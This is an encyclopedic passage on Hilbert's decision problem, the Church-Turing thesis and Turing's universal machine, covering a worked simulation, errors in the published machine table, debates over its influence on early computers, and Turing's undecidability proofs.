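# Turing's universal machine and the Church-Turing thesis

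## The decision problem and the idea of an effective method

The Church-Turing thesis is the claim that a Turing machine can compute every function whose values a person could find by rote, following a finite list of exact instructions with pencil and paper. A Turing machine is an abstract device with finitely many internal states that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape, one square at a time, according to a fixed table of rules. *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936), by the English mathematician Alan Turing, introduced these machines, including a universal machine, which reads a description of any other Turing machine from its tape and does what that machine would do. The American logician Alonzo Church had reached an equivalent claim in a very different way some months earlier, in *An Unsolvable Problem of Elementary Number Theory* (1936).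 Computer scientists rely on the thesis whenever they conclude that no algorithm can solve a problem because no Turing machine can.

Church and Turing were working on a question in logic, not on electronic computers, which did not yet exist. To answer the question, they needed an exact account of what calculation is.

### Hilbert and Ackermann's question

In 1928 the German mathematicians David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann published a textbook that named an open question, the Entscheidungsproblem or "decision problem", as the main problem of mathematical logic. It concerns first-order logic, which they called the functional calculus. Formulas in this logic combine predicates ("x is red", "x admires y") with the connectives "not", "and", "or" and "if … then", and with the quantifiers ∀ ("for every") and ∃ ("there is"). A formula is universally valid if it is true whatever the predicates mean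 and whatever objects the variables range over. It is satisfiable if it is true for at least one choice of meanings and objects. Hilbert and Ackermann wanted a procedure that would determine, in finitely many operations, whether any given formula is valid. A procedure for satisfiability would also suffice, because a formula is valid exactly when its negation is not satisfiable.

Here is a formula to decide:

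∃y∀x Rxy → ∀x∃y Rxy

Read Rxy as "x admires y". The formula then amounts to this: if there is somebody whom everyone admires, then everyone admires somebody. That is true in any company of people, and it stays true if R means "is smaller than" or anything else, so the formula is valid. Now turn it round:

∀x∃y Rxy → ∃y∀x Rxy

The statement "If everyone admires somebody, there is somebody whom everyone admires" is not logically valid, because it is false when two people each admire only themselves. Most readers can work this out with a little thought. Hilbert and Ackermann wanted a method that would decide whether any formula is valid, whatever its length, without requiring any thought.

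Logicians already had an effective method for propositional logic, a smaller part of logic that has no quantifiers, only whole statements p, q and so on joined by connectives. A truth table shows whether a formula is a tautology, the propositional counterpart of a valid formula. For example, (p → q) ∨ (q → p) has two letters, each either true or false, so its table has four rows. The part p → q is false only in the row where p is true and q is false, and in that row q → p is true. The formula is therefore true in all four rows, which makes it a tautology. A formula with n letters needs 2ⁿ rows, so twenty letters already require more than a million, but the method always finishes and gives an answer. The American logician Stephen Kleene, in *Mathematical Logic*, traced the idea to Charles Peirce in 1885 and Gottlob Frege in 1891, and credited Jan Łukasiewicz and Emil Post with first exploiting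 it fully, in 1921.

Truth tables do not work for first-order formulas with quantifiers. A table would need a row for every meaning of the formula's predicates over every possible collection of objects, including infinite ones. Checking only the finite collections would not be enough, because some statements are true over all of them but false over an infinite one. An example is the statement that no relation has all of these properties: everything bears it to something, nothing bears it to itself, and whenever a bears it to b and b bears it to c, a bears it to c. This is true over any finite collection, since a chain of objects each bearing the relation to the next must eventually return to one of its members, which by the third property would then bear the relation to itself. It is false over the whole numbers, because "less than" has all three properties.

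Church and Turing put the question in terms of proof, asking whether one can determine if a given formula follows from the axioms of first-order logic by the rules of that logic. Church (1936) pointed out in a footnote to *A Note on the Entscheidungsproblem* that this is equivalent to asking whether the formula is valid, because Gödel had shown in 1930 that every valid formula has a proof. Gödel's result supplies half of a decision method. One can list all possible proofs in order of length and wait for a proof of the formula to appear. If the formula is valid, a proof will eventually appear. If it is not, the search never ends, and the searcher never learns from it that no proof exists.

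A method for deciding whether any first-order formula is valid would also settle every question of provability in a theory with finitely many first-order axioms, because a statement A is a theorem of such a theory exactly when the formula "axioms → A" is valid. The same method could show whether the theory was consistent, by testing whether both a statement and its negation had proofs. In a 1921 lecture, Hilbert's student Heinrich Behmann spoke of a "philosophers' stone" that would let mathematicians hand over the proving of theorems to labourers. Logicians did find methods for special cases, including Leopold Löwenheim's in 1915 for formulas whose predicates all apply to one object at a time, and one by Frank Ramsey in Cambridge for formulas that begin with universal quantifiers and contain no others.

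According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rise and Fall of the Entscheidungsproblem*, not everyone shared Hilbert's optimism. In 1928, the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy expected no such system of rules to exist and was glad, because with one "our activities as mathematicians would come to an end". John von Neumann also thought the problem unsolvable, but admitted in 1927 that he had no idea how to prove it.

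### What counts as a method

Von Neumann's difficulty was real. Someone can show that a method exists by producing one, which everyone will recognise as a method. But to show that none exists, they have to rule out all methods, including those nobody has thought of yet, and for that they need to know what a method is.

Logicians use the word "effective" here, with "mechanical" and "systematic" as synonyms, and none of the three has its everyday sense. By the definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), a method for reaching some result is effective when it meets four conditions:

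1. It consists of a finite number of exact instructions, each written in finitely many symbols.
2. It produces the result in a finite number of steps, provided that nobody makes a mistake.
3. A human being could carry it out, in practice or in principle, with no machinery beyond paper and pencil.
4. It demands no insight, intuition or ingenuity from that person.

The truth-table test meets all four conditions. Searching through proofs for a given formula fails the second condition whenever the formula has no proof. The advice to "look for a clever substitution" in calculus fails the fourth. The words "in principle" mean that the worker may use as much paper, time and patience as the task requires, so an effective method may be too slow to use in practice. The truth-table test is still effective for a formula with three hundred letters, although the table would have more rows than there are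 atoms in the observable universe.

An effective method also has to cover a whole class of questions. For a single formula the problem is trivial, because either "write yes" or "write no" gives the right answer, even if nobody knows which. Church's first example asks, for any exponent n, whether there are positive integers x, y and z with xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ. In 1936 nobody had a method that they knew to be correct. Since Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's last theorem in the 1990s, we have known that it is correct to answer yes for 1 and 2 and no for everything else. Those instructions were already correct in 1936, so whether an effective method exists does not depend on whether anyone has found it.

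Decision problems are usually stated in terms of functions. The truth-table test, for instance, finds the values of a function T, where T(x) is 1 if the formula x is a tautology and 0 if it is not. A decision method for first-order logic would be an effective method of finding the values of a function like T, defined over all the formulas of first-order logic.

The person in the third and fourth conditions matches a real occupation. In 1936 a "computer" was someone who did calculations for a living, and governments, businesses and research establishments employed many thousands of them to work through tables and sums by rote. Turing begins his account of his machines by comparing a machine to "a man in the process of computing a real number", and when he writes of the numbers that people would naturally regard as computable, he means the numbers such a worker could calculate. The thesis of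 1936 is about what these workers could calculate. Whether some physical device might calculate more is a separate question, although later writers have often used the same name for both.

### Church, Turing and Post

Three people proposed exact replacements for the loose idea of an effective method within about eighteen months. Church was first, presenting his proposal to the American Mathematical Society on 19 April 1935 and publishing it in April 1936. One of his two definitions uses the lambda calculus, a notation in which an expression such as λab.a(a(b)) stands for a rule that takes two inputs, a and b, and applies a to b twice. Church used this expression for the number 2, λab.a(b) for 1, λab.a(a(a(b))) for 3, and so on. Calculation consists of substitution. For example, the rule "add one" is λnab.a(n(a,b)), which applies a once more than n does. Applied to 2, it gives λab.a(2(a,b)).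 Since 2(a,b) stands for a(a(b)), the result is λab.a(a(a(b))), which is 3. A function of positive integers is lambda-definable if some expression turns every input into the right output in this way.

Church's other definition uses equations, and he credited the idea to Gödel and Jacques Herbrand. Write S(x) for the number after x. Two equations then fix addition:

add(x, 1) = S(x)
add(x, S(y)) = S(add(x, y))

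To find add(2, 2), we write the second 2 as S(1). The lower equation gives S(add(2, 1)), and the upper one turns this into S(S(2)), which is 4. A function is recursive, in Church's sense, if some finite set of equations yields exactly one value for every input using only substitution of numbers for variables and of equals for equals. Church's student Kleene did most of the work of proving that the recursive functions and the lambda-definable functions are the same. Church then proposed to define an effectively calculable function as a recursive function. In the *Note*, which the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* received on 15 April 1936, he concluded that the decision problem has no solution.

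Turing's paper reached the London Mathematical Society on 28 May 1936. He was 23 and a fellow of King's College, Cambridge, and had learned of the decision problem the year before in lectures by the mathematician Max Newman. Instead of starting from formal systems, as Church had, Turing analyzed what a clerk at a desk does when calculating. He modeled this with a machine that has a tape, and he called a number computable if such a machine can write down its decimal. Like Church, he concluded that the decision problem is unsolvable. When he learned of Church's work, he added an appendix, dated 28 August, outlining a proof that his machines can compute exactly what is lambda-definable.

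Emil Post, working in New York, knew Church's paper but not Turing's. In *Finite Combinatory Processes*, Post (1936) imagined a worker in an endless row of boxes, each empty or marked with a single stroke. Following a fixed list of numbered directions, the worker can mark the present box, erase its mark, move one box to the right or left, and check whether the box is marked. This is so close to a Turing machine that the editor of the *Journal of Symbolic Logic*, which received the paper on 7 October 1936, added a note saying that Post had written it independently. The three-page paper has no counterpart to the universal machine and does not settle the decision problem. Post had gone much further in private during the early 1920s, with a system that he later matched to Turing's universal machine, but his account of it, written around 1941, was not published until 1965.

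Post expected his formulation to be equivalent to Church's but did not prove it. He was right, since lambda-definability, recursiveness, Turing's machines and Post's formulation all define the same functions of positive integers.

### The thesis and its converse

Church had called his proposal a definition. Post objected that it was a "working hypothesis" about what human beings are able to calculate, and that presenting it as a definition "blinds us to the need of its continual verification". The objection is fair, because a definition cannot be wrong, whereas Church's proposal would be wrong if some effective method found the values of a function that is not recursive.

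Stated as a claim, with Turing's machines on one side, the Church-Turing thesis reads:

*Every function whose values an effective method can find is computable by a Turing machine.*

The converse, that an effective method can find the values of every function a Turing machine computes, needs little argument. The machine's table of rules is a finite list of exact instructions, and a clerk with enough paper could follow them without understanding them and reach every value the machine does. The thesis itself is harder to justify because it connects an informal idea, which the fourth condition leaves somewhat vague, to a mathematically exact one. The case for it rests largely on Turing's analysis of what a human computer can do.

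Turing's answer to the decision problem depends on the harder direction of the thesis, that every effective method can be carried out by a Turing machine. His proof shows only that no Turing machine decides every formula of first-order logic. The thesis extends this result to all effective methods. Without it, Hilbert could have replied that the right method was one that Turing's machines were too limited to carry out.

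"Computable by a Turing machine", "recursive" and "lambda-definable" apply to the same functions of positive integers, so the thesis can be stated with any of these terms and cover the same functions. Church's version and Turing's still differ in meaning, because Church's does not mention machines. The word "thesis" came later, from Kleene. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he introduced the name "Church's thesis" in 1952 and also seems to have introduced "Church-Turing thesis" in 1967, reserving it for the version about Turing machines. Some writers prefer "Turing-Church thesis".

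### Why the paper has two dates

Turing's paper is cited as both 1936 and 1937. It appeared in volume 42 of the *Proceedings of the London Mathematical Society*, which the Society issued in parts over those two years. In *The Essential Turing*, the philosopher Jack Copeland (2004) used the title pages of those parts to date pages 230 to 240 to 30 November 1936 and the rest, starting partway through section 5, to 23 December. Turing's biographer Andrew Hodges, in *Turing Sources*, dates the first part to 23 November and agrees on the second. Either way, the whole paper was in print before the end of 1936, and Copeland calls the date 1937 incorrect.

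In 1937 the *Proceedings* published a three-page sequel by Turing, *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem. A Correction*, which repaired formal errors that the Swiss logician Paul Bernays had noticed in the proof about the decision problem. The repairs did not change the conclusion. In the sequel, Turing gave the original paper's year as "1936-7".

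## How Turing's universal machine works

A Turing machine's tape has a left end and extends infinitely to the right. Each square of the tape is blank or holds one symbol from a fixed, finite alphabet. The square the machine is reading is the scanned square. Turing called the machine's states "m-configurations". A state is only a label that determines which rules apply.

The rules form a table, with one line for each combination of state and scanned symbol that can come up. The line gives the symbol to leave on the square (a new one, the old one, or a blank to erase it), whether to move one square left or right or stay put, and the next state. The current state and scanned symbol alone determine each step. Turing called such machines "automatic" to distinguish them from "choice machines", which sometimes stop for an outside operator to decide what comes next. Church named them "Turing machines"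 in a 1937 review (De Mol 2018, *Turing Machines*).

States also serve as a very small memory. If a machine goes into one state after reading a 0 and a different one after reading a 1, its state still records that digit when it moves to the next square. Anything too long to fit into finitely many states has to go on the tape.

### A machine with four rules

Turing's first example machine prints 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on forever, on every other square of a tape that starts blank. It has four states, here called a, b, c and d, and starts in a. The sign □ stands for a blank.

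| State | Scanned symbol | Print | Move | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | □ | 0 | right | b |
| b | □ | nothing | right | c |
| c | □ | 1 | right | d |
| d | □ | nothing | right | a |

Its first five moves go like this:

| Move | State | Scanned square | Action | Tape afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | first | print 0, go right, enter b | 0 |
| 2 | b | second | go right, enter c | 0 □ |
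| 3 | c | third | print 1, go right, enter d | 0 □ 1 |
| 4 | d | fourth | go right, enter a | 0 □ 1 □ |
| 5 | a | fifth | print 0, go right, enter b | 0 □ 1 □ 0 |

After the fourth move the machine is back in state a on a blank square, as it was at the start, so the cycle repeats. The table has no line for a scanned 0 or 1 because the machine never returns to a square it has printed on.

Turing put results on alternate squares and left the squares between them for temporary marks, which a machine can write beside a symbol to find it again later and then erase. The example above doesn't need these marks, but his next one does. It prints 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0 and so on, with each run of 1s one longer than the last. A finite set of states can't keep count of runs that grow without limit, so the machine writes an x beside every 1 in the latest run, goes to the end of the sequence and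 prints a single 1, and then prints one more for each x, erasing the x's as it goes. When no x is left, it prints a 0 and starts again.

### From rule table to number

A rule table is a finite list, so it can be written as a string of letters. Turing wrote each rule as a string with five parts: current state, scanned symbol, symbol printed, move and next state. A rule that prints nothing is treated as reprinting the scanned symbol. He then replaced the states and symbols with a code that needs only a few letters, however large the machine is. The first state becomes DA, the second DAA and the third DAAA. A blank becomes D, 0 becomes DC and 1 becomes DCC. The letters L, R and N stand for left, right and no move. Finally, he replaced each letter with a digit (A is 1, C is 2, D is 3, L is 4, R is 5 and N is 6) and the semicolon that separates rules with 7.

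| Rule | In letters | In digits |
|---|---|---|
| a □ 0 R b | DADDCRDAA | 313325311 |
| b □ □ R c | DAADDRDAAA | 3113353111 |
| c □ 1 R d | DAAADDCCRDAAAA | 31113322531111 |
| d □ □ R a | DAAAADDRDA | 3111133531 |

Strung together, the rules make up what Turing called the machine's standard description:

DADDCRDAA;DAADDRDAAA;DAAADDCCRDAAAA;DAAAADDRDA;

In digits this gives a single whole number, the description number:

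31332531173113353111731113322531111731111335317

A machine's rules can be recovered exactly from its number. Each 7 ends a rule, and within a rule each 3 begins a new state or symbol. The symbol that the third rule prints is given by the number of 2s following the third 3 after the second 7. There are two, so the rule prints a 1. A machine's number therefore fixes the machine completely, but one machine has many numbers, because reordering its rules or adding a rule that never applies changes the number and not the behaviour. Most numbers, such as 8, describe no machine. Since every machine has a number, all machines can be put in a single list, and Turing's proof that no machine can solve certain problems starts from that list.

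### One step of the universal machine

The universal machine, which Turing called U, has a fixed rule table of its own. Its tape begins with the standard description of some other machine, say the four-state machine above, which Copeland calls M. A double colon marks the end of the description. After that comes the workspace, where U writes a series of snapshots of M, each with a colon in front of it. (Turing's term for a snapshot was "complete configuration".)

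A snapshot has to record everything on M's tape, which square M is scanning, and M's state. Turing did this in one line by writing the state directly in front of the scanned symbol. At the start M is in state a on a blank square, so the snapshot is a□. After one move there is a 0 on the tape and M is in state b on the blank next to it, so the snapshot is 0b□. After two moves the snapshot is 0□c□. On U's tape these appear in the letter code as DAD, DCDAAD and DCDDAAAD.

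Suppose that M has made two moves and U is about to work out the third. The 0 on its own in the workspace is the digit that M printed on its first move.

:: :DAD :0 :DCDAAD :DCDDAAAD

U now goes through these steps, using the blank squares between the letters for marks.

1. *Mark the current state and symbol.* U goes to the latest snapshot and writes a y beside each letter of the state and of the symbol after it. Here that is DAAAD, state c on a blank.
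2. *Find the rule that matches.* U goes left to the last rule in the description, puts a z beside its semicolon to show that it has tried that rule, and writes an x beside the letters of the rule's state and scanned symbol. It then compares the x letters with the y letters, one pair at a time. The last rule begins DAAAAD, which has an A too many. U clears the x's and y's, returns to step 1, and tries the rule before. That one begins DAAAD, so it matches.
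3. *Mark what the rule orders.* The matching rule is DAAADDCCRDAAAA. U writes a u beside DCC and R, the symbol to print and the move, and a y beside DAAAA, the next state.
4. *Divide up the old snapshot.* The symbol just before the scanned square gets x's, everything before that gets v's, and everything after the scanned symbol gets w's. Here the v part is DC, the x part is D and there is no w part. The old state and the scanned symbol get no marks, because the rule is about to replace them.
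5. *Print any new digit.* If the rule puts a 0 or a 1 on a blank square, U prints that digit by itself at the end of the tape, between colons. Here it prints 1.
6. *Write the next snapshot.* U copies the marked pieces to the end of the tape, in an order that depends on the move. For a move to the right the order is v, x, u, y, w, which places the new state after the symbol just printed. For a move to the left it is v, y, x, u, w, and for no move v, x, y, u, w. Here U writes DC, D, DCC and DAAAA, and adds a D for the fresh blank square that M has reached.

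The workspace now reads:

:: :DAD :0 :DCDAAD :DCDDAAAD :1 :DCDDCCDAAAAD

The last snapshot decodes to 0□1d□, which matches the third line of the table of moves. U erases its marks and returns to step 1. The digits standing alone between colons are 0 and 1 so far, and as U continues, they form the sequence that M prints.

The six steps do not depend on M, so they would be the same for a machine with a million states, far more than U has. U keeps the code for M's state on its tape instead of using a state of its own to represent it, and the code can be any length because U compares and copies one letter at a time. In a 1948 lecture that Copeland quotes, the mathematician John von Neumann said that one might expect this to be impossible, and asked how an automaton could be at least as effective as one "of twice its size and complexity". Turing had explained in a lecture the year before that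 the complexity of the imitated machine is all on the tape. U can even run on its own description, imitating itself as it imitates another machine.

### The mistakes in the published table

The procedure above corrects errors in Turing's table for U, which does not work as published. Turing built the table from small reusable routines that find, copy, compare and erase symbols. Post examined it in detail and listed the errors in an appendix to a 1947 paper, which Copeland reprints.

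Post's one major correction concerns the D at the end of step 6. In the published table, U copies only the marked pieces, which in the example leaves DCDDCCDAAAA. This snapshot ends in a state with no symbol after it, because M is scanning a square it has never visited. An unused square is blank on U's own tape, but a snapshot has to represent a blank with the letter D. Without that D, U finds a state but no symbol when it next looks for both. The opening snapshot has the same fault, since the table writes DA instead of DAD, so U would get stuck before simulating a single move. Post added a line that supplies the missing D when U marks up the snapshot.

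Turing also misplaced the semicolons. U recognises a rule by the semicolon before it, but Turing put one after each rule, so the first rule had none before it. A description that U can use must begin with a semicolon instead of ending with one.

Donald Davies, who in 1947 was on the small team building a computer to Turing's design at the National Physical Laboratory in London, found these errors independently, along with one that is not on Post's list. By the time U finds that a rule doesn't match, it has already erased some of the y's beside the current state and symbol. Under the published table, U then moves on to the next rule without restoring them. The simulation of M would fail immediately, because U tries M's rules from last to first and the rule for the starting state comes first in the description. Davies fixed this by sending U back to step 1 after each failed match. The z's stay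 in place, so U does not try the same rule twice.

When Davies told Turing about the errors, Turing grew impatient and made clear that he thought Davies was wasting both their time. Davies returned to the errors almost fifty years later and wrote about them for Copeland's volume. He redesigned U with 147 states and 295 instructions, numbering the simulated machine's states in binary instead of with strings of A's, and ran it on a computer. When it simulated a version of Turing's 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1 example, it printed the right digits. Davies tested his design on only this one machine and did not test a corrected version of Turing's original table, which he thought would be extraordinarily slow to run. Each error in Turing's table takes only a line or two to fix, and none casts doubt on the idea of a universal machine.

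Post also complained that conventions had crept into Turing's definition of a machine. By one such convention, Turing's example machines never overwrite a 0 or a 1, and U's separate list of digits relies on this. If a machine changes its digits, U still produces the right snapshots, but the list shows the digits in the order in which the machine first printed them on blank squares, which may differ from what ends up on its tape. In a draft letter to Church, Turing replied that he had always meant the machine without any conventions, and had adopted them only for convenience when describing particular machines.

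### The program as data

M's rules and M's tape are both written as letters on squares, and U marks, compares and copies them with the same routines. M's rule table, which is its program, is therefore input to U.

Turing's universal machine held its program on the same tape as its data, which was new. In the nineteenth century, Charles Babbage planned an Analytical Engine that would take its instructions from punched cards strung together with ribbon, rather like a program on a tape. But the cards stayed outside the machine's memory, and the Engine could only carry out their instructions. Turing nevertheless judged, in 1950, that the Engine would have been universal, so a machine can be universal without storing its program in its memory. The early electronic machines were further from Turing's design, because operators had to plug cables and set switches to give the British codebreaking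 machine Colossus or the American ENIAC a new task.

U marks the letters of the description on its tape and later erases the marks, but never changes the letters themselves. A computer that keeps its instructions in rewritable memory can also change them. Turing's 1945 design for a computer used this to make the machine do different things depending on an earlier result. In his 1947 lecture, he said that it also offered a way for a machine to learn from experience. A more ordinary consequence is software that takes other software as input, such as a compiler, which translates a program from a language convenient for people into the code that a processor executes. People borrow the same idea when they call the text typed into a language model its program.

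### Did the universal machine lead to the computer?

Working computers with stored programs appeared in the late 1940s, and historians disagree about how much they owe to the paper of 1936.

One route to the stored-program computer began with a problem of speed. J. Presper Eckert and John Mauchly, who led the building of ENIAC at the University of Pennsylvania, were planning a successor called EDVAC. If a card reader fed in the instructions, the fast electronic parts would sit idle most of the time, waiting for the next one. Eckert planned to keep the instructions where he meant to keep numbers, in tubes of mercury that stored digits as pulses of sound. Each pulse was sent through the tube again when it reached the far end. According to Copeland, the two engineers had this idea before von Neumann joined them as a consultant in 1944, and without thinking of anything like a universal machine.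 In the spring of 1945, von Neumann described the planned computer in *First Draft of a Report on the EDVAC*, which circulated widely.

Turing joined the National Physical Laboratory in October 1945 and had probably written *Proposed Electronic Calculator*, his design for the Automatic Computing Engine (ACE), by the end of that year. Copeland calls it the first relatively complete specification of an electronic stored-program digital computer. It included circuit diagrams, sample programs and a cost estimate of £11,200.

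The ACE had no tape. In his 1947 lecture Turing explained that if a problem needs three million entries and the next one could be anywhere among them, a machine with a tape would have to move past about a million entries on average to reach it. The ACE was to have some 200 mercury tubes instead, each holding 1,024 binary digits, with an average wait of about half a millisecond. Its instructions moved numbers from place to place, and some of those places did arithmetic on the numbers they received. Programmers were to position every instruction so that it came out of its tube just in time to be carried out.

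The Laboratory was slow to build it. A small pilot model ran its first program in May 1950. By then Turing had left for Manchester University, where a very small machine called the Baby had become the first electronic stored-program computer to run a program, on 21 June 1948.

Copeland argues that the universal machine lay behind all this. He cites a 1972 letter from the physicist Stanley Frankel, who recalled that in about 1943 or 1944 von Neumann urged him to study Turing's paper and credited Turing with the fundamental conception of the computer. He also cites a 1946 report in which von Neumann and two colleagues remark that formal logic easily shows that suitable instruction codes exist. Arthur Burks, a co-author, later confirmed that this referred to Turing's universal machine. In Manchester, the engineers Frederic Williams and Thomas Kilburn built the Baby after Turing's old teacher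 Max Newman, who knew the 1936 paper as well as anyone, had explained to them how a computer works. In a 2015 essay, Copeland and G. Sommaruga even wrote that Turing had described "a solid three-dimensional machine" in 1936.

Corry (2017), in *Turing's Pre-War Analog Computers*, rejects that reading. He argues that the machines of 1936 were purely mathematical, and cites the physical calculators Turing later worked on. In 1937 Turing worked on an electric multiplier made of relays. In 1939 he started on a device with pulley wheels, modelled on a tide-predicting machine in Liverpool, to help with a single problem about prime numbers. The idea of a universal machine played no part in either, and neither Turing nor von Neumann mentioned it in their 1945 proposals. Much of the opposing testimony dates from decades later, and not all of it is consistent. Randell (2023) quotes a 1955 obituary in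 which Newman himself wrote that the new machines were in principle realisations of the universal machine, "though their designers did not yet know of Turing's work". Haigh (2013), in *Actually, Turing Didn't Invent the Computer*, says that few people in the 1940s understood how Turing's work related to actual computers.

Newman was wrong about von Neumann, at least from the second half of 1945. The typescript of a lecture that von Neumann gave or prepared at about that time describes the universal machine and calls the idea "simple and neat". But he had already written the *First Draft*, and the lecture spends more than twice as long on networks of idealised nerve cells as a way of describing circuits. The lecture shows that he admired Turing's result but doesn't show that he had used it. Edgar Daylight, who writes on the history of computing, objects to treating this as a yes-or-no question,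 since much of what von Neumann knew was never written down.

The case for Turing's influence is strongest where the same people were involved. He designed the ACE himself and by 1947 was calling such computers "practical versions of the universal machine", and Newman is a clear link to Manchester. The case is much weaker for EDVAC, because Eckert's worry about speed was reason enough to store the instructions, whether or not anyone had proved that a universal machine was possible. The dispute is partly about what there was to invent. *Less is more in the Fifties* (2017) criticizes writers for often treating the EDVAC design, the stored program and the universal machine as one thing. Turing had shown that a single fixed machine can do the work of all the others, but not how to build one fast enough to be useful.

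### Finite memory

A real computer also has a fixed amount of memory at any given time, while U has an unlimited tape, and no engineer can remove this difference. The computer is therefore strictly a finite-state machine. If it keeps running without new input, it must eventually return to an earlier configuration and repeat itself from then on. Turing said in 1947 that a machine with a finite memory "can only execute periodic operations". The sequence 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, … never settles into a repeating pattern, so no computer with a fixed memory could print it forever, though one of Turing's simplest machines can.

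In practice, a computer would not run long enough for its finite memory to force it to repeat a configuration. The 200 mercury tubes planned for the ACE could hold 204,800 binary digits, which allows 2²⁰⁴⁸⁰⁰ different contents, a number with more than 61,000 digits. The number of configurations a computer would have gone through at a million per second since the Big Bang has only 24 digits. Finite memory instead limits a program when it runs out of memory and stops.

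When a computer runs out of memory, its owner can add more without changing the processor or its instructions, and the program can continue past the point where the smaller machine would have failed. A turnstile or a simple vending machine keeps its whole memory in its states, so one has to redesign its rule table to make it count higher. Like the computer's processor, U's control is fixed and finite. U has used only finitely many squares at any moment, but there must always be another square when it reaches the edge. When people call an ordinary computer universal, or a programming language Turing-complete, they mean that it could do whatever any Turing machine can do if it had enough time and memory.

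Computers find things in memory by address, and an address with a fixed number of digits can pick out only so many places. Davies observed that access by address therefore cannot provide unlimited memory. A tape avoids the problem because the machine only needs to move to an adjacent square. A computer can do something similar by sending commands such as "next disk" and "previous disk" to storage outside its numbered memory. A program written that way can use as much storage as is supplied.

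### Small universal machines and their price

Universal machines can be small. In 1956 the American mathematician Claude Shannon showed that any Turing machine can be reduced to two states by adding symbols, or to two symbols by adding states, so there is a universal machine with only two states. Researchers then competed to keep both numbers low. Marvin Minsky found a universal machine with seven states and four symbols in 1962, and in 2009 Turlough Neary and Damien Woods published one with six states and four symbols and another with five of each. In 2007 Alex Smith, then a student, proved that a machine with two states and three symbols is universal in a looser sense. Some logicians doubted that it should count, because it never halts and has to start on a tape already filled with an endless, non-repeating pattern.

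Systems that nobody designed for calculation can be Turing-complete too. In Rule 110, each cell in a row is on or off, and eight rules determine its next state from its current state and those of its two neighbours. Matthew Cook proved that Rule 110 can carry out any computation, given a suitable starting row. The Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised in 1970, can do the same on a grid of cells.

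Whatever a tiny rule table leaves out has to go into the input, so the smallest universal machines need elaborate codes to represent even a simple problem. For decades, the known ways of running ordinary Turing machines on these machines were exponentially slow. In 2006, Woods and Neary found a way with only a polynomial slowdown.

Turing's U is slow. After 1,000 moves, M's snapshot has about 1,000 symbols, and U's tape holds about half a million because U keeps every snapshot. To copy one letter, U goes back to the beginning of the tape, finds the mark, and then travels to the end. By a rough count, the total work grows with the fourth power of the number of moves simulated, so simulating twice as many moves takes U about sixteen times as many steps.

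For the people who built computers in the 1940s, universality was relatively easy to achieve. In the 1946 report that Burks later explained, he, von Neumann and Herman Goldstine wrote that practical considerations were decisive in choosing an instruction code. The code had to work with simple equipment and handle the important problems clearly and fast.

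## What no Turing machine can decide

A universal machine can simulate every other Turing machine, but there are questions that no Turing machine can answer in every case. Turing found his first example by considering the list of all machines ordered by description number.

The real numbers do not fit on a list, as the German mathematician Georg Cantor had shown in the nineteenth century. Write each number between 0 and 1 in binary, as an endless sequence of 0s and 1s, and suppose that a list of such sequences begins like this:

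| | 1st digit | 2nd digit | 3rd digit | 4th digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence 1 | **0** | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Sequence 2 | 0 | **0** | 1 | 0 |
| Sequence 3 | 1 | 1 | **1** | 1 |
| Sequence 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | **0** |

The digits on the diagonal are 0, 0, 1, 0. Changing each of them gives a sequence that starts 1, 1, 0, 1. It differs from sequence 1 in the first digit, from sequence 2 in the second, and so on, so it is nowhere on the list. The same method gives a missing sequence for any other list. Since the machines can be listed and the sequences cannot, most sequences have no machine that prints them, and most real numbers are uncomputable. This counting argument does not identify a specific question that no machine can answer.

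### Turing's diagonal argument

Turing called a machine circle-free if it prints 0s and 1s forever, and circular if it prints only finitely many, either because it stops or because it keeps moving without printing more. A sequence is computable if some circle-free machine prints it.

The diagonal argument seems to lead to a contradiction when applied to the sequences that circle-free machines print. If we list these machines in order of their numbers and change every digit on the diagonal, the resulting sequence differs from every sequence on the list, so no machine prints it. But a machine could seemingly print it easily, by simulating the nth circle-free machine until it has printed n digits and changing the last one to get the nth digit.

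The mistake is to assume that a machine can find "the nth circle-free machine". To do so, it would have to go through the description numbers and pick out those that belong to circle-free machines. A machine can carry out every other step of the recipe, so this must be the step that no machine can do. That is already a proof, but Turing thought it might leave readers feeling that "there must be something wrong". He therefore gave a second proof, which uses the diagonal without changing its digits and shows where the machine fails.

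Suppose that there is a machine D that takes any description number and correctly reports whether the machine it describes is circle-free. Combine D with the universal machine to make a machine H, which goes through the whole numbers one at a time. For each number, H does the following:

1. It uses D to test whether the number belongs to a circle-free machine. If not, H moves on to the next number.
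2. If it does, H adds one to its count of circle-free machines. Call the new count R.
3. H simulates the machine it has just found until that machine has printed R digits, and then prints the last of these digits itself.

H thus prints the first digit printed by the first circle-free machine, the second digit printed by the second, and so on. H must itself be circle-free, because D always gives an answer, every machine H simulates eventually prints enough digits, and there is always another circle-free machine to find.

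But H is a machine, so it has a description number, K, which it will eventually reach. Suppose H has found four circle-free machines by then and printed four digits. If D reports that K belongs to a circle-free machine, H must find the fifth digit that machine K prints. Machine K is H, so H starts to simulate itself. The simulated H prints the same four digits, reaches K and starts to simulate H in turn, and so on without end. H never prints a fifth digit, so it is circular and D is wrong. If D reports instead that K belongs to a circular machine, H skips K and goes on printing forever, which makes it circle-free. D is wrong in both cases, so no such machine can exist.

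Turing then turned to a simpler question, whether a given machine ever prints a 0. Suppose a machine E could always answer it. For any machine M, let M₁ be a copy that prints some other mark in place of M's first 0, M₂ a copy that does so for the first two 0s, and so on. A machine G can write out the descriptions of M, M₁, M₂ and the rest in turn, test each with E, and print a 0 whenever E finds that a machine never prints one. If M prints exactly two 0s, then M and M₁ both print a 0 but M₂ does not, so G prints a 0 at the third test. If M prints infinitely many 0s, every copy still prints some, so G never prints a 0.

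Testing G with E would therefore show whether M prints infinitely many 0s. The same procedure works for 1s, and the two results together would show whether M is circle-free. No machine can determine that, so E cannot exist.

### From machines to logic

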